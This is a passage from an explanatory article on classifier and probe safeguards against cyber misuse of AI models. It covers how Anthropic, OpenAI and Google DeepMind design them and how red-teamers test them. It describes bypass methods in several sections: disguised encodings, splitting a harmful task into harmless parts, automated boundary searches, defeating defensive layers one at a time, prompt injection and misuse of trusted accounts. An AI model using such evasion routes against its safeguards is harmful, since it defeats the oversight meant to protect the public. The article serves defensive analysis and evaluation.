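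Suppose the system blocks any reply with a final score above 0. If the probe gives 4 and the larger classifier gives −2, the final score is 2.2 − 0.9 = 1.3, and the system blocks the reply even though the larger classifier's score favoured allowing it. With a probe score of 1 and a classifier score of −3, the final score is −0.8 and the reply continues. A high probe score can therefore outweigh a mildly negative score from the larger classifier. The larger classifier can't outweigh a probe score that is too low for escalation, because it never runs on that exchange. But the probe keeps scoring as the reply grows, so an exchange that looked innocent at the start can still trigger escalation later.

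### Fable 5's cyber classifiers

Anthropic's System Card describes Fable 5's two-stage cyber check as modelled on the constitutional classifiers, but gives no escalation rate or weights. The Sonnet 4.5 figures are only a rough guide, partly because they come from classifiers for weapons of mass destruction. Cybersecurity questions are much closer to the ordinary programming that many people use Claude for, so the probe on Fable 5 may well escalate a larger share of traffic.

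To train the cyber classifiers, Anthropic collected exchanges that violated its policy and altered them to resemble the kinds of jailbreak that worried it most. It then repeatedly added attacks from its automated red-teamers, which are AI systems that search for ways past the safeguards. It weighted the data towards long agentic tasks, in which the model uses software tools over many steps, because it thinks widespread abuse would happen through such tasks.

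That emphasis makes sense if the main fear is a criminal who tries to have the model carry out an entire break-in. It may have made the classifiers better at recognising a long intrusion than a short question about one piece of code, since a classifier usually does best on the kind of material most common in its training data.

Fable 5 also kept the narrower weapons classifiers of earlier models, and its broad new biology classifiers came on top of these.

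In September 2026, Anthropic kept the two-stage cyber design for Fable 5.1 but described the probe differently. The Fable 5 probe escalates traffic it flags as "suspicious", while the Fable 5.1 probe escalates traffic it flags as "cyber related". If the wording is exact, the newer probe mainly detects the subject, and the larger classifier judges whether the traffic is harmful. This would take more compute, but an attacker would have to hide that the conversation was about hacking at all, which is harder than making the hacking look innocent.

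### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind do it

The fast biology classifier that OpenAI used in 2025 was a topic filter of this kind. *Constitutional Classifiers++* contrasts it with Anthropic's low-compute stage, which looks for jailbreak attempts. In the bookshop, OpenAI's method would send every question about a last chapter for a closer look, while Anthropic's would send only those that seemed meant to draw out the ending.

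By 2026, OpenAI was using the main model's activations too. In its account of preparing GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, OpenAI reported that it had added activation classifiers for cyber abuse with the earlier GPT-5.6, and that they were part of a significant improvement in the system's robustness.

Google DeepMind has published far more about how its probes work. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This research informed the probes Google has since deployed on Gemini. The probes in the study read only what the user sends, not the model's reply.

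Their two-stage system uses the larger model differently from Anthropic's. If the probe's score is very low, the system allows the request, and if the score is very high, it treats the request as an attack. It sends only the requests with scores in between to a general-purpose model, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, which makes the decision. Sending about 8% of requests to Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone, and some settings beat Flash at about one-fiftieth of its cost, though the margins of error overlap. The design saves money by not sending obvious attacks to the larger model, but this also means that the larger model never checks a harmless user's request if the probe wrongly scores it as an obvious attack.

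"Lower error" here also reflects Google's priorities. The researchers gave false positives on ordinary requests a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5, and false positives on harmless security questions that resemble attacks a weight of 2. A rise of one percentage point in false positives on ordinary requests therefore counts as much as a rise of ten points in missed attacks. Anthropic had nearly the opposite priorities when it launched Fable 5, accepting many false positives to reduce missed detections. It might not choose the probe that scores best on Google's measure.

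A probe that catches most attacks in short prompts can miss nearly all of them in long ones. The simplest probe, which averages its score over all tokens, missed about 14% of short attacks but 99% of attacks buried in very long prompts, because a few harmful sentences barely change an average taken over hundreds of thousands of tokens. Kramár and colleagues did better with a probe that scores each run of ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest score. It missed only 3% of the long attacks.

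Keeping the highest score creates the opposite danger of false alarms, because a longer text has more places where something harmless can look bad. One such design wrongly flagged 82% of harmless long prompts, but the version the researchers selected flagged only about 1%. Training the probe directly on long prompts instead gave similar accuracy but raised training costs 22-fold. Long prompts are a particular problem for coding assistants, because programmers routinely give them whole collections of source files.

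Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques, including both the probes and the larger models, did not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence. Anthropic's conclusion was more optimistic, but the two teams tested different subjects with different methods, so the results don't directly conflict. Attacks on software are probably harder to distinguish from innocent requests than questions about nerve agents are.

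### The layers around the classifier

Because some attacks will get past classifiers, developers also use other safeguards. Sharma and colleagues compare these layers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. An extra layer adds little protection if the same attacks get past it. For example, a prompt that appears to come from a licensed tester may get past both the main model and a classifier.

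Refusal training is the innermost layer and requires no extra system at run time. Access controls depend on who is asking, and Anthropic can apply them separately for each subject. At launch, it planned to offer selected biologists a version of Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber safeguards still on. OpenAI blocks GPT-6 Astra from creating exploits for general users, and Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that trusted users in OpenAI's Daybreak programme will eventually get access to more complex work.

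Anthropic also controls access to Mythos 5.1 by offering it through a product. Claude Security uses the model to scan a company's code for vulnerabilities and suggest repairs for a person to review. It is open to all customers on the Enterprise plan, who get some of the stronger model's ability without unrestricted access to it.

All these measures work only if people reach the model through Anthropic's systems. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without any classifiers. The System Card says that a sophisticated, well-funded and determined state could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. Anthropic therefore counts security against theft among its protections, along with rewards for reporting bypasses and plans for responding to them quickly.

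Reviewing conversations afterward can catch misuse that the classifiers miss in real time, including misuse that no single conversation reveals. A customer with ten accounts might use each one to ask the bookshop's chatbot whether a different suspect is innocent. Nine of the answers together would identify the murderer, even though no single answer does. The shop can notice this pattern only if it keeps the conversations long enough to compare them.

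For this reason, Anthropic began requiring on 9 June 2026 that all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic be stored for 30 days, including traffic that reaches the models through other companies' cloud services. The change affected organisations with zero data retention agreements, under which Anthropic had not kept their conversations. Anthropic already stored conversations from its consumer plans, according to its support page. The company promised not to train models on the new data and to log every time a person looked at it. Anthropic's privacy page says the data is deleted automatically after 30 days unless the safety systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

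Anthropic wanted the stored data to find new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests, and to identify false positives. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds another use, detecting stolen passwords and keys, which is hard without a record of how an account normally behaves.

Many businesses objected, especially in regulated industries. A bank or law firm may have to tell its clients about every outside company that stores their information, and may face strict rules about who can read it. OpenAI saw a chance to attract these businesses. *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (Axios, August 2026) reported that OpenAI was testing "Private Safety Processing" with early customers. The system looks for patterns of misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal, while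 the customer keeps zero data retention.

Anthropic followed in September with a plan, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, to let customers hold the data themselves. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of a customer's traffic, which can stay in the customer's cloud account, encrypted with the customer's own keys. Warnings go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to review the conversations. Anthropic planned to phase this in from later that autumn, and in the meantime gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

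The interim arrangement is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's argument that checking each interaction and immediately discarding it is not enough. However, large, identifiable companies are probably less likely to misuse the model than anonymous users. The permanent arrangement restores comparison across sessions, but where customers choose fully automated review, Anthropic's staff will have fewer conversations from which to learn about new bypasses.

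## Known kinds of bypass and the weakness each one uses

Bypasses exploit different weaknesses, so fixing one may not prevent another. For example, training a classifier on disguised text doesn't stop an attacker who uses plain text. Attackers also combine methods, such as splitting up a question and disguising the answer.

### Requests that look legitimate

In a dual-use subject, an attacker may only need to describe the work as a defender would. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks how people break the encryption that banks use. That person might want a history, a cryptography lesson or instructions for an attack. An invented job or a fictional setting makes the purpose even harder to judge.

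Suppose 1,000 people send the same request, of whom 990 are defenders and 10 are attackers. A classifier that reads only the request must treat them all alike, so it either blocks the 990 defenders or lets the 10 attackers through.

A developer can block the ambiguous requests, as Anthropic does with its safety margin, or check who is asking. Anthropic says the bypass in the Amazon report, which preceded the June suspension, affected only requests within that margin. Some harmful requests will look innocent enough to pass however wide the margin is. Checking identity blocks fewer harmless users but depends on the honesty of the people who pass the check.

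### Disguised content

A large model can often follow a riddle or an improvised code that a smaller classifier can't decode. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) attributes this weakness to the classifier's smaller computing budget.

Anthropic's exchange classifier helps by reading the reply alongside the request that set up the code. Activation probes may help more. If the main model has decoded a disguised request, its activations may reflect the meaning, so the probe doesn't have to decode the text itself. Anthropic reports that signs of harm can appear in the activations before the model begins its reply.

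Disguise also makes the model less useful to the attacker. *Constitutional Classifiers++* measured this with GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but only 49% under one disguising method and 32.3% under another. Guessing would score about 25%, so someone who needs reliable chemistry would get little from the second method. The difference between the two methods worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that preserve more of the model's ability.

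Expert testers found universal bypasses of the two-stage system without a probe, but needed substantial effort and automated tools. The researchers suggest training the main model to resist requests to disguise its output. A complete ban on such requests would be too broad, since programmers have ordinary reasons to encode and transform text.

### Harmful tasks divided into harmless parts

A decomposition attack splits a harmful goal into requests that achieve it together, although none achieves it alone (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*). It works because the classifier judges a smaller unit of activity than the one that causes the harm. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, divides each of 253 harmful tasks into three to nine parts, six on average. To check that the parts looked harmless, the researchers ran three guard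 models on each part without the rest of the task.

The obvious countermeasure is to judge a longer stretch of activity. Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 records of agents at work, many of them simulated. Monitors that judged the agent's actions did well overall. In the decomposition tests, they scored a harmful record higher than a harmless one about 95% of the time.

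The monitors were much worse at raising the alarm at the right moment. In one record, an agent commits to sending a password-stealing email at message 25 and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. An alarm at message 1 would interrupt work that was still harmless, and an alarm at message 71 would come too late to recover the data. Pramod and colleagues gave a monitor credit only if its first alarm came after the agent first committed to something harmful and before it completed the goal. By that measure, every monitor did poorly on decomposition attacks.

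Monitoring would probably be harder in live use, because the benchmark measures how many harmful records a monitor catches while wrongly flagging up to 10% of harmless ones. That limit is 200 times the 0.05% of real traffic that Anthropic's 2026 system refused, although a developer could send flagged conversations to a reviewer instead of blocking them.

Stored traffic can reveal the parts of a request that an attacker spreads over several conversations or accounts, but not what the same person asks a competitor's model. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) points out that attackers must also know which parts to ask for and how to combine them. Decomposition is therefore more useful to an expert who wants to save time than to a beginner who doesn't know the steps.

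### Automated search that learns from blocks

Each time a system blocks or allows a request, the user learns a little about where the boundary lies. A program can collect far more of this information than a person can. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in February 2026, reports that an automated search found universal bypasses of both Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers. The only feedback the search used was whether each request was blocked.

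A better classifier may not stop such a search, because the search adapts to the classifier's boundary. UK AISI instead recommends monitoring many requests together for suspicious patterns. Its search sent at least 660,000 queries to each system, from accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. If half of 660,000 queries were blocked and the developer closed each account after 100 blocks (both figures are invented for illustration), an attacker would need 3,300 accounts. A simple rule like this can make a search much harder without improving the classifier.

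An attacker with many stolen accounts could still spread the queries across them, so the developer also has to recognise when the same attacker is using several accounts. A strict limit would also block some honest users, especially security engineers.

The search also took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it with UK AISI's help. For now, most people can't do this.

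### Defeating the layers one at a time

Several layers of defence are much stronger than one if an attacker has to get past all of them in a single attempt. Suppose that there are three layers, each of which independently stops 90% of attempts. Only one attempt in 1,000 gets past all three:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

If the attacker can tell which layer stopped an attempt and can keep whatever worked against the others, getting past each layer takes about ten attempts on average, or about 30 in total instead of 1,000. *STACK* (2025) describes an attack of this kind, which finds a bypass for each component of a layered system in turn.

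The layers also differ in strength. UK AISI's search targeted only the classifiers, and the researchers used a basic, human-made jailbreak to get past the main model's own refusals. They say such jailbreaks are much easier to develop than attacks on the classifiers. Refusal training may therefore add little protection against someone who can already defeat the classifiers.

Developers can make the layers harder to attack separately. Sharma and colleagues intended their input classifier to catch attempts to get round the output classifier, so text written to defeat the output classifier might set off the input classifier. Combining the scores of a probe and a larger classifier, as Anthropic did on Sonnet 4.5, also helps, because the attacker sees only the combined decision. A developer could also give the same response whichever layer triggers it, but that conflicts with telling users what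 happened. Fable 5's notice that it has switched to another model is useful to an honest user, but it also lets an attacker distinguish a classifier's block from the main model's refusal.

### Routes the classifier does not cover

One way to avoid the classifier altogether is to use a second model. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) found that people can do more harm by giving the difficult but harmless steps to a strong, guarded model and the easy but harmful ones to a weaker model without safeguards. They can also use the strong model to improve the weaker one in advance. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that training an open model on a guarded model's harmless answers made the open model better at dangerous chemistry.

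Classifiers against distillation, such as those on Fable 5, can make it harder to collect answers in bulk, but they offer less protection against someone who needs only a few. Because the guarded model's answers are harmless on their own, a content classifier could stop such a person only by blocking much of the subject, as Anthropic did with biology at launch. Developers can at least test how much their model adds to what weaker, already available models can do.

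Instructions can also reach an agent through an email or web page it reads during a task. This is called prompt injection, and the user may be its victim. In Pramod and colleagues' tests, monitors that judged the agent's actions could almost always tell successful injections from failed ones, while monitors that judged the content of the conversation did barely better than chance. It therefore matters a great deal whether an agent's classifier checks what the model is doing or only what people have asked for.

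An attacker can also get around classifiers by using a trusted account. Anthropic wants better ways to limit high-risk cyber abilities to "known good actors", and its programmes for vetted professionals already relax some safeguards. Someone who steals a vetted tester's password, or a tester who turns dishonest, can use those abilities without defeating a classifier. To reduce this risk, the developer can relax only the safeguards each customer needs relaxed and review the conversations afterwards. But a penetration tester's normal work looks like an attack, so reviewers face the same ambiguity the vetting was meant to resolve.

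### The limits of judging text by its meaning

Developers have partial remedies for all these weaknesses, but theory suggests that no filter can be complete. Glukhov and colleagues gave three arguments for this in 2023, each with different assumptions.

The argument about computer programs uses Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation. Under this theorem, no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Being malicious is such a property if it depends on what the program does. The theorem assumes idealised computers with unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real ones. It also doesn't rule out a classifier that is right about nearly every program people write.

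Another argument covers replies of limited length and so comes closer to real use. It makes three assumptions:

- The model can apply any reversible code that the user describes.
- The user may know how to reverse a code that the filter doesn't know.
- An encoded version of a forbidden text is as forbidden as the original, if the user can decode it.

Now take any harmless reply, such as "Good morning". Some code turns the name of the murderer in the bookshop's novel into "Good morning", and the customer may know that code. A filter that sees only the reply can't rule this out, so by the third assumption it must block "Good morning". The same reasoning applies to every other reply. If Σⁿ is the set of all texts up to length n, and P is the set that the filter may allow, the result is:

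P = ∅ or P = Σⁿ

The filter must block everything or allow everything. This strong result depends on the filter seeing only the reply. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover a filter that reads the request and the reply together, and that they didn't consider methods that use the model's internal representations. Anthropic's newer system reads the request and reply together and uses internal representations. The first assumption also overstates what attackers can do, because real models make mistakes when they apply complicated codes, as the GPQA results suggest.

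The remaining argument is that a user can build a forbidden answer from permitted parts, even if the filter reads both sides of a conversation. Even if the filter allows only two different replies, a user can extract any text one binary digit at a time, as long as each request is a separate conversation and the filter doesn't block the instructions. At eight digits per character, a text of 1,000 characters would take 8,000 conversations. This is possible in theory, but it would be slow and easy to notice in stored traffic.

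### Filters with less computing power than the model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that must run faster than the model they guard. Its main theorem relies on time-lock puzzles, which encrypt a message so that opening it takes a chosen amount of computation. A puzzle is quick to make, but solving it takes many steps that can't be done in parallel.

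One well-known puzzle starts with a number r and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n:

r^(2^t) mod n

In a small example, r = 2, t = 10 and n = 77. Someone who knows only these numbers has to square ten times. The person who made the puzzle knows that 77 = 7 × 11 and can use a shortcut. Since (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, they can replace the exponent 2¹⁰ = 1,024 with its remainder after division by 60, which is 4. The answer is 2⁴ = 16. Real puzzles use numbers too large to factor and far more squarings.

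A harmful request can be hidden in an innocent-looking one and locked with a puzzle that the main model has time to solve but the filter doesn't. Ball and colleagues prove that, for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell such requests from innocent ones. They assume that secure time-lock puzzles exist, that innocent requests are varied enough to hide something in, and that the filter has no access to the model's internals.

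The theorem proves that such models exist, but it doesn't show that Claude or ChatGPT is one of them. The model in the proof was designed to look for hidden puzzles, solve them and obey what it finds, and the researchers call its behaviour contrived. They argue that flaws which once seemed artificial have led to real attacks, including the theft of over $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum in 2016. That is a fair reason to take the result seriously, but it doesn't show how likely such an attack is. The theorem doesn't cover activation probes, because they read the model's internals, though this doesn't prove that they are secure.

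A filter could instead check the reply, which might be plainly harmful even if the request was not. Ball and colleagues have a second theorem for this case, which holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. They construct a model and a standard of harm for which recognising a harmful reply requires solving a puzzle too hard for any efficient filter. They note that if harm is easy to recognise, an output filter is easy to build. The theorem is therefore more relevant to replies whose consequences are hard to foresee, such as a business plan that subtly excludes certain customers, than to a reply that contains working ransomware in plain code.

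### Why bypasses can still be rare and expensive

On 9 June 2026, the day Anthropic released Fable 5, the US standards agency NIST announced another impossibility proof, by its scientist Apostol Vassilev. According to NIST, no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Vassilev adapted Gödel's incompleteness theorem, under which any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable.

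The proof supports less than the announcement claims. The unprovable statement in Vassilev's paper is that every program able to produce a certain forbidden prompt is longer than a given length. This is about how briefly the prompt can be described, not whether it is harmful or whether a filter would block it. Even a filter that blocked every prompt, and so could not be bypassed, would be unable to prove all such statements. Showing that a bypass exists therefore takes a further argument.

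CNAS points out that a classifier learns an approximate boundary from examples and that no classifier generalises perfectly to requests it hasn't seen, so bypasses are to be expected. Anthropic also thinks complete robustness is probably impossible, and compares jailbreaks to the flaws that exist in all software.

A developer can change how many bypasses a system has, how long they take to find and how useful the resulting answers are, none of which the theorems specify. Wider margins leave fewer harmful requests that can easily get past the classifier, account bans make searching harder, and forcing attackers to use heavy disguises makes the answers worse. NIST similarly aims to make finding a new bypass take more resources than attackers have. It recommends constant red-teaming, regular updates to the guardrails, and plans to limit the damage and recover quickly when a bypass succeeds.

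How much work a bypass must take to deter attackers depends on who they are. A few weeks of skilled work would deter most petty criminals but not a government. Once somebody publishes a universal bypass, everyone else can use it with almost no effort until the developer fixes the fault.

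## Testing the classifier before release

Before release, a developer needs to find out how often its classifier misses undisguised harmful requests and how much work it takes to bypass it deliberately. For example, a bookshop could learn how often its chatbot gives away endings by asking it for the endings of 500 novels. To learn how long a determined person would need to trick the chatbot into revealing one, the shop would have to hire someone to try.

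AI developers measure how often a classifier misses harmful requests with fixed benchmarks, which use the same tasks for every model. To measure how much work a bypass takes, they have other AI systems attack the classifier, pay bounties to people who find bypasses, and give expert red-teamers early access. Anthropic did all of this before it released Fable 5. Some testers got nothing harmful out of the model, while one team had a working jailbreak within a few hours.

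### Three misses in 410 runs

Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs on ExploitBench, a fixed benchmark that tests whether a model can write exploits. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch, and has to build a working exploit. A program then checks which of 16 milestones the model has reached, the last of which is running arbitrary code. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5 reached the last milestone on more than half of the flaws, so the classifiers were tested on work that could have ended in a real exploit.

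Three misses in 410 runs is a miss rate of 0.7%. The true rate could be higher, because 410 runs are only a sample. If the classifiers missed 1.9% of such runs on average, they would miss three or fewer out of 410 only about 5% of the time. This puts the 95% upper bound on the miss rate at about 2%.

This calculation treats the 410 runs as independent, which they weren't. Anthropic ran the model ten times on each flaw, and in five of those runs a program told the model to keep trying if it gave up early. Ten attempts on the same flaw probably give a classifier similar inputs. Suppose all three misses came from one flaw, and count a flaw as missed if the classifiers missed any of its ten runs. Then the classifiers missed one flaw in 41, or 2.4%, with an upper bound of about 11%. Anthropic didn't publish which flaws the misses came from, so the right bound is uncertain, but it is probably above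 2%.

Both bounds apply only to runs like those tested, in which a model made long attempts to exploit a browser flaw without instructions to hide what it was doing. The miss rate for ransomware requests could be quite different, especially if the person asking has spent a week learning how to disguise them.

In another test, which used single requests, a partner that Anthropic doesn't name asked Fable 5 for help with planning attacks, writing exploits and evading defences. Fable 5 complied with 0% of these requests, even when the partner added one of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. This is good evidence that an amateur couldn't bypass Fable 5's safeguards with a jailbreak copied from the internet. But a developer can train its classifiers on public jailbreaks, so we can learn little from this test about new ones.

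OpenAI deliberately fills its benchmark with hard cases. For GPT-5.6, it used borderline conversations from real traffic, cases that its investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples of misuse it had not seen in practice. Its monitoring system caught 94.8% of the biology cases but only 80.6% of the cyber cases. The 80.6% is not comparable with Anthropic's 99.3% on ExploitBench, because a sustained attempt to exploit a browser is much easier to recognise than a borderline question.

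A benchmark can also become too easy. By September 2026, the classifiers on Fable 5.1 had reached the top of Anthropic's own test of harmful cyber requests. Anthropic can still use that test to detect a decline, but not to measure further improvement.

### The turns before a flag

On average, Fable 5's classifiers flagged an ExploitBench run after 27 turns. A turn is one step of the model's work, such as running a command and reading the result, and each run could last up to 300 turns. If an exploit takes 200 turns, a block at turn 27 is early enough to stop it. But the classifiers may have flagged some runs much earlier or later than the average. If they flagged half the runs at turn 4 and the other half at turn 50, the average would also be 27.

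What the model produces before the classifiers flag a conversation matters more than how many turns the flag takes. In 27 turns, the model might explain how the flaw works and write an input that crashes the program, which may be all a skilled attacker needs. Someone who gets the answer they want in the first turn still has it when the classifiers flag the conversation 26 turns later. The benchmark's milestones would show how far the model had got before each flag, but Anthropic reported only the average number of turns.

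Some delay in detecting misuse is hard to avoid, because people who write exploits and people who repair code both start by reading the code, compiling it and finding out what makes it crash. 10a Labs, one of Anthropic's outside testers, spent about 20 hours trying to get ransomware past the classifiers and failed. It found that they reacted to risky keywords and also to the broader pattern of the work once enough pieces had appeared together. A classifier that waits for a pattern interrupts fewer programmers, but an attacker can collect the early pieces and then start a new conversation before the pattern becomes clear.

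### Attacks run by other AI systems

An automated attacker changes its approach when the classifier blocks it, so it is a harder test than a fixed list of requests. Anthropic built one from a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without refusal training. It has up to 400 turns to get the target model to complete short hacking tasks, and it can return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block. This lets it divide a task into small parts, as a real attacker might.

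The attacker completed 73% of the tasks against Opus 4.7 and 57% against Opus 4.8, each with its default safeguards, but only 5% against Fable 5. Anthropic had designed the tasks so that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually do them, so the low figure reflects Fable 5's safeguards rather than a lack of ability. Anthropic doesn't consider the 5% a significant weakness, because some of the tasks were simple and dual-use. That is reasonable, but a stronger attacker might complete more.

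OpenAI used far more computing power on GPT-5.6, running automated searches for universal jailbreaks for over 700,000 GPU-hours. It then tested the best one on CyberGym, a benchmark in which models reproduce known software flaws. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. The jailbreak therefore barely reduced the model's ability, unlike the heavy disguises that had ruined Claude's answers to science questions. With blocking on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0% of the tasks at first and none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. OpenAI had fixed this jailbreak, which is much easier than preventing new ones.

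In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence independently ran automated attacks on Anthropic's models. Franco used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, including hate speech, fraud and hacking. An open model without safeguards wrote the attacks. In one method, it wrote several prompts, kept the most promising and built on them. In another, it reworded each request once to make it more persuasive, for example by claiming a professional reason.

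These two methods together succeeded in 2.72% of attempts on Fable 5, compared with 5.76% on Opus 4.8. In cybersecurity the gap was much wider, at 0.28% on Fable 5 and 9.24% on Opus 4.8, though the 0.28% comes from only 4 successes in about 1,450 attempts. Fixed disguises, such as encoding the request, almost never worked on either model.

A low attack success rate can mean that a model resists attacks well or just that it answers less often. Fable 5 gave no reply to 44% of the attempts, while Opus 4.8 gave none to 9%. Among the searches that got a reply, Franco found nearly the same success rate, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. An unanswered attack has still failed, so Fable 5's lack of replies does offer protection, but that protection may shrink if the developer later makes the model answer more often.

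It isn't clear how much of this was due to the classifiers. Franco reached the models through an outside gateway and did not model all the safeguards around the live products, such as output filters. Some of the empty replies may have been classifier blocks, since the standard API for Fable 5 returns a block by default. Most of the 7,826 requests concerned subjects that Fable 5's new classifiers don't cover, so the overall figure mainly tests the model's own training to refuse. The cyber figure is more relevant here and is consistent with what Anthropic found.

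### Deciding whether an attack worked

Researchers use language models to judge replies because nobody can read hundreds of thousands of them. A judge can wrongly count an attack as successful when the reply begins "Sure, here is" but contains nothing useful. It can also miss a successful attack. Franco found replies that opened with a refusal and then listed the forbidden information as things "to recognise".

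An earlier version of Franco's study used three judges, but one of them confirmed 99–100% of the suspected successes, so it added almost nothing to the vote. The current version uses five judges from different companies and counts a success only if at least four agree. The share of suspected successes that each judge called harmful ranged from 20.0% to 66.5%, so the measured success rate depends heavily on how many judges have to agree.

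| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 does best under every rule, so its top ranking is fairly reliable. Whether Fable 5.1 does worse than Opus 4.8 depends on the rule. The absolute rates are less reliable, because no one has checked a large sample of the verdicts by hand. The judges also saw only replies that a simpler scoring program had already marked as suspicious, so they couldn't correct anything it missed.

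Studies also use different judges. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), which compares six widely used judging methods on the same human-labelled replies, points out that this makes results hard to compare. ExploitBench avoids the problem when it measures ability, because a program can check whether an exploit runs, but there is no such check for whether an explanation would help an attacker.

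### What hours without a universal bypass measure

In January 2026, Anthropic published tests of the two-stage classifiers for weapons of mass destruction. Red-teamers spent over 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts to bypass them. Anthropic reported one high-risk vulnerability and no universal bypass.

Anthropic ran bounties on Fable 5's cyber safeguards with Gray Swan, a company that organises red-teaming contests. By 5 June 2026, the public bounty had received about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimated at around 1,000 hours of work. No one found a universal bypass. Two people or teams each found a bypass for a single task, and both tasks were among the simpler, more dual-use ones.

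The public contestants, however, attacked Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5. Its safeguards were similar to Fable 5's, with the same classifier and a probe trained on the same data. A separate private bounty on Fable 5 received 2,000 submissions, none successful. If each submission had the same independent chance of success, the 95% upper bound on that chance would be about 0.15%, or 3 divided by 2,000. At that rate, another 2,000 submissions would produce three successes on average.

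The hours can be turned into a rough estimate of what a universal bypass costs. Suppose that testers find one every m hours on average, at a steady rate. The chance that they find none in T hours is:

e^(−T/m)

With T = 1,000, this chance is 5% when m is about 330. So if testers spend 1,000 hours without finding a universal bypass, it is unlikely that similar testers would need less than about 330 hours to find one. For the 1,700 hours in the January tests, the figure is about 570. Ten people working eight hours a day would put in 330 hours in about four days.

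This estimate is the minimum effort needed to find a universal bypass. No amount of testing can prove that one doesn't exist, just as a combination lock that nobody has opened after 1,000 hours of trying still has a combination. Unsuccessful testing does show that testers with the same skill and tools would probably need a long time to find a bypass.

Test results depend heavily on the testers' skill and tools. Contestants made 100,000 attempts in 1,000 hours, or one every 36 seconds on average, which suggests many quick tries rather than careful engineering. Anthropic acknowledges that contestants had no API access, so they couldn't run highly automated attacks, and that they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. The bounty rules therefore excluded UK AISI's automated boundary search, which was already known to work on similar systems.

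Hours of expert effort are still useful for comparing systems if the same experts attack them under the same conditions. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI)'s *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, UK AISI researcher Davies (2025) says the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours. Even so, UK AISI had jailbroken every system it tested. Davies also found that more capable models were barely harder to jailbreak, and credited the gains to engineering work on safeguards.

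### How far expert red-teamers got

Experts can bring their own software, adapt to what they learn and spend days on one idea. Anthropic expected Fable 5's classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by the best red-teamers. It gave UK AISI the final launch version of the cyber safeguards and published the institute's interim findings in the System Card.

Within a few hours, UK AISI developed a jailbreak that got the model to answer single-turn questions about offensive hacking, including finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, the team had extended the method to longer tasks in which the model used software tools. The jailbreak sometimes got the model to carry out several malicious steps in a row. UK AISI could not yet get the model to complete long tasks reliably, but was working on changes that might make this possible. The testing was still under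 way when Fable 5 went on sale.

UK AISI's result only partly fits Anthropic's conclusion that the safeguards are "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break. The description matches what UK AISI had found so far for complete, long attacks, but not for single answers, which took a few hours to get. The result also shows the limits of the zero-compliance test, in which 30 public jailbreaks had failed on the same kind of request, because UK AISI was able to make a new one that worked.

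UK AISI warned against using its times to rank Fable 5 against other models, because the testing window was short and the institute had to adapt its methods to long tasks. Anthropic would defend its decision to concentrate on long tasks by arguing that they cause most of the serious damage, and the findings give that decision some support.

Other experts also had partial success. Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI safeguards, found a method that made Opus 4.8, which had nearly the same safeguards as Fable 5, exploit a Firefox vulnerability. The team had developed the method on an earlier version and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. It then spent about five days on UK AISI's boundary search without finding a universal bypass, though it got some single-turn answers.

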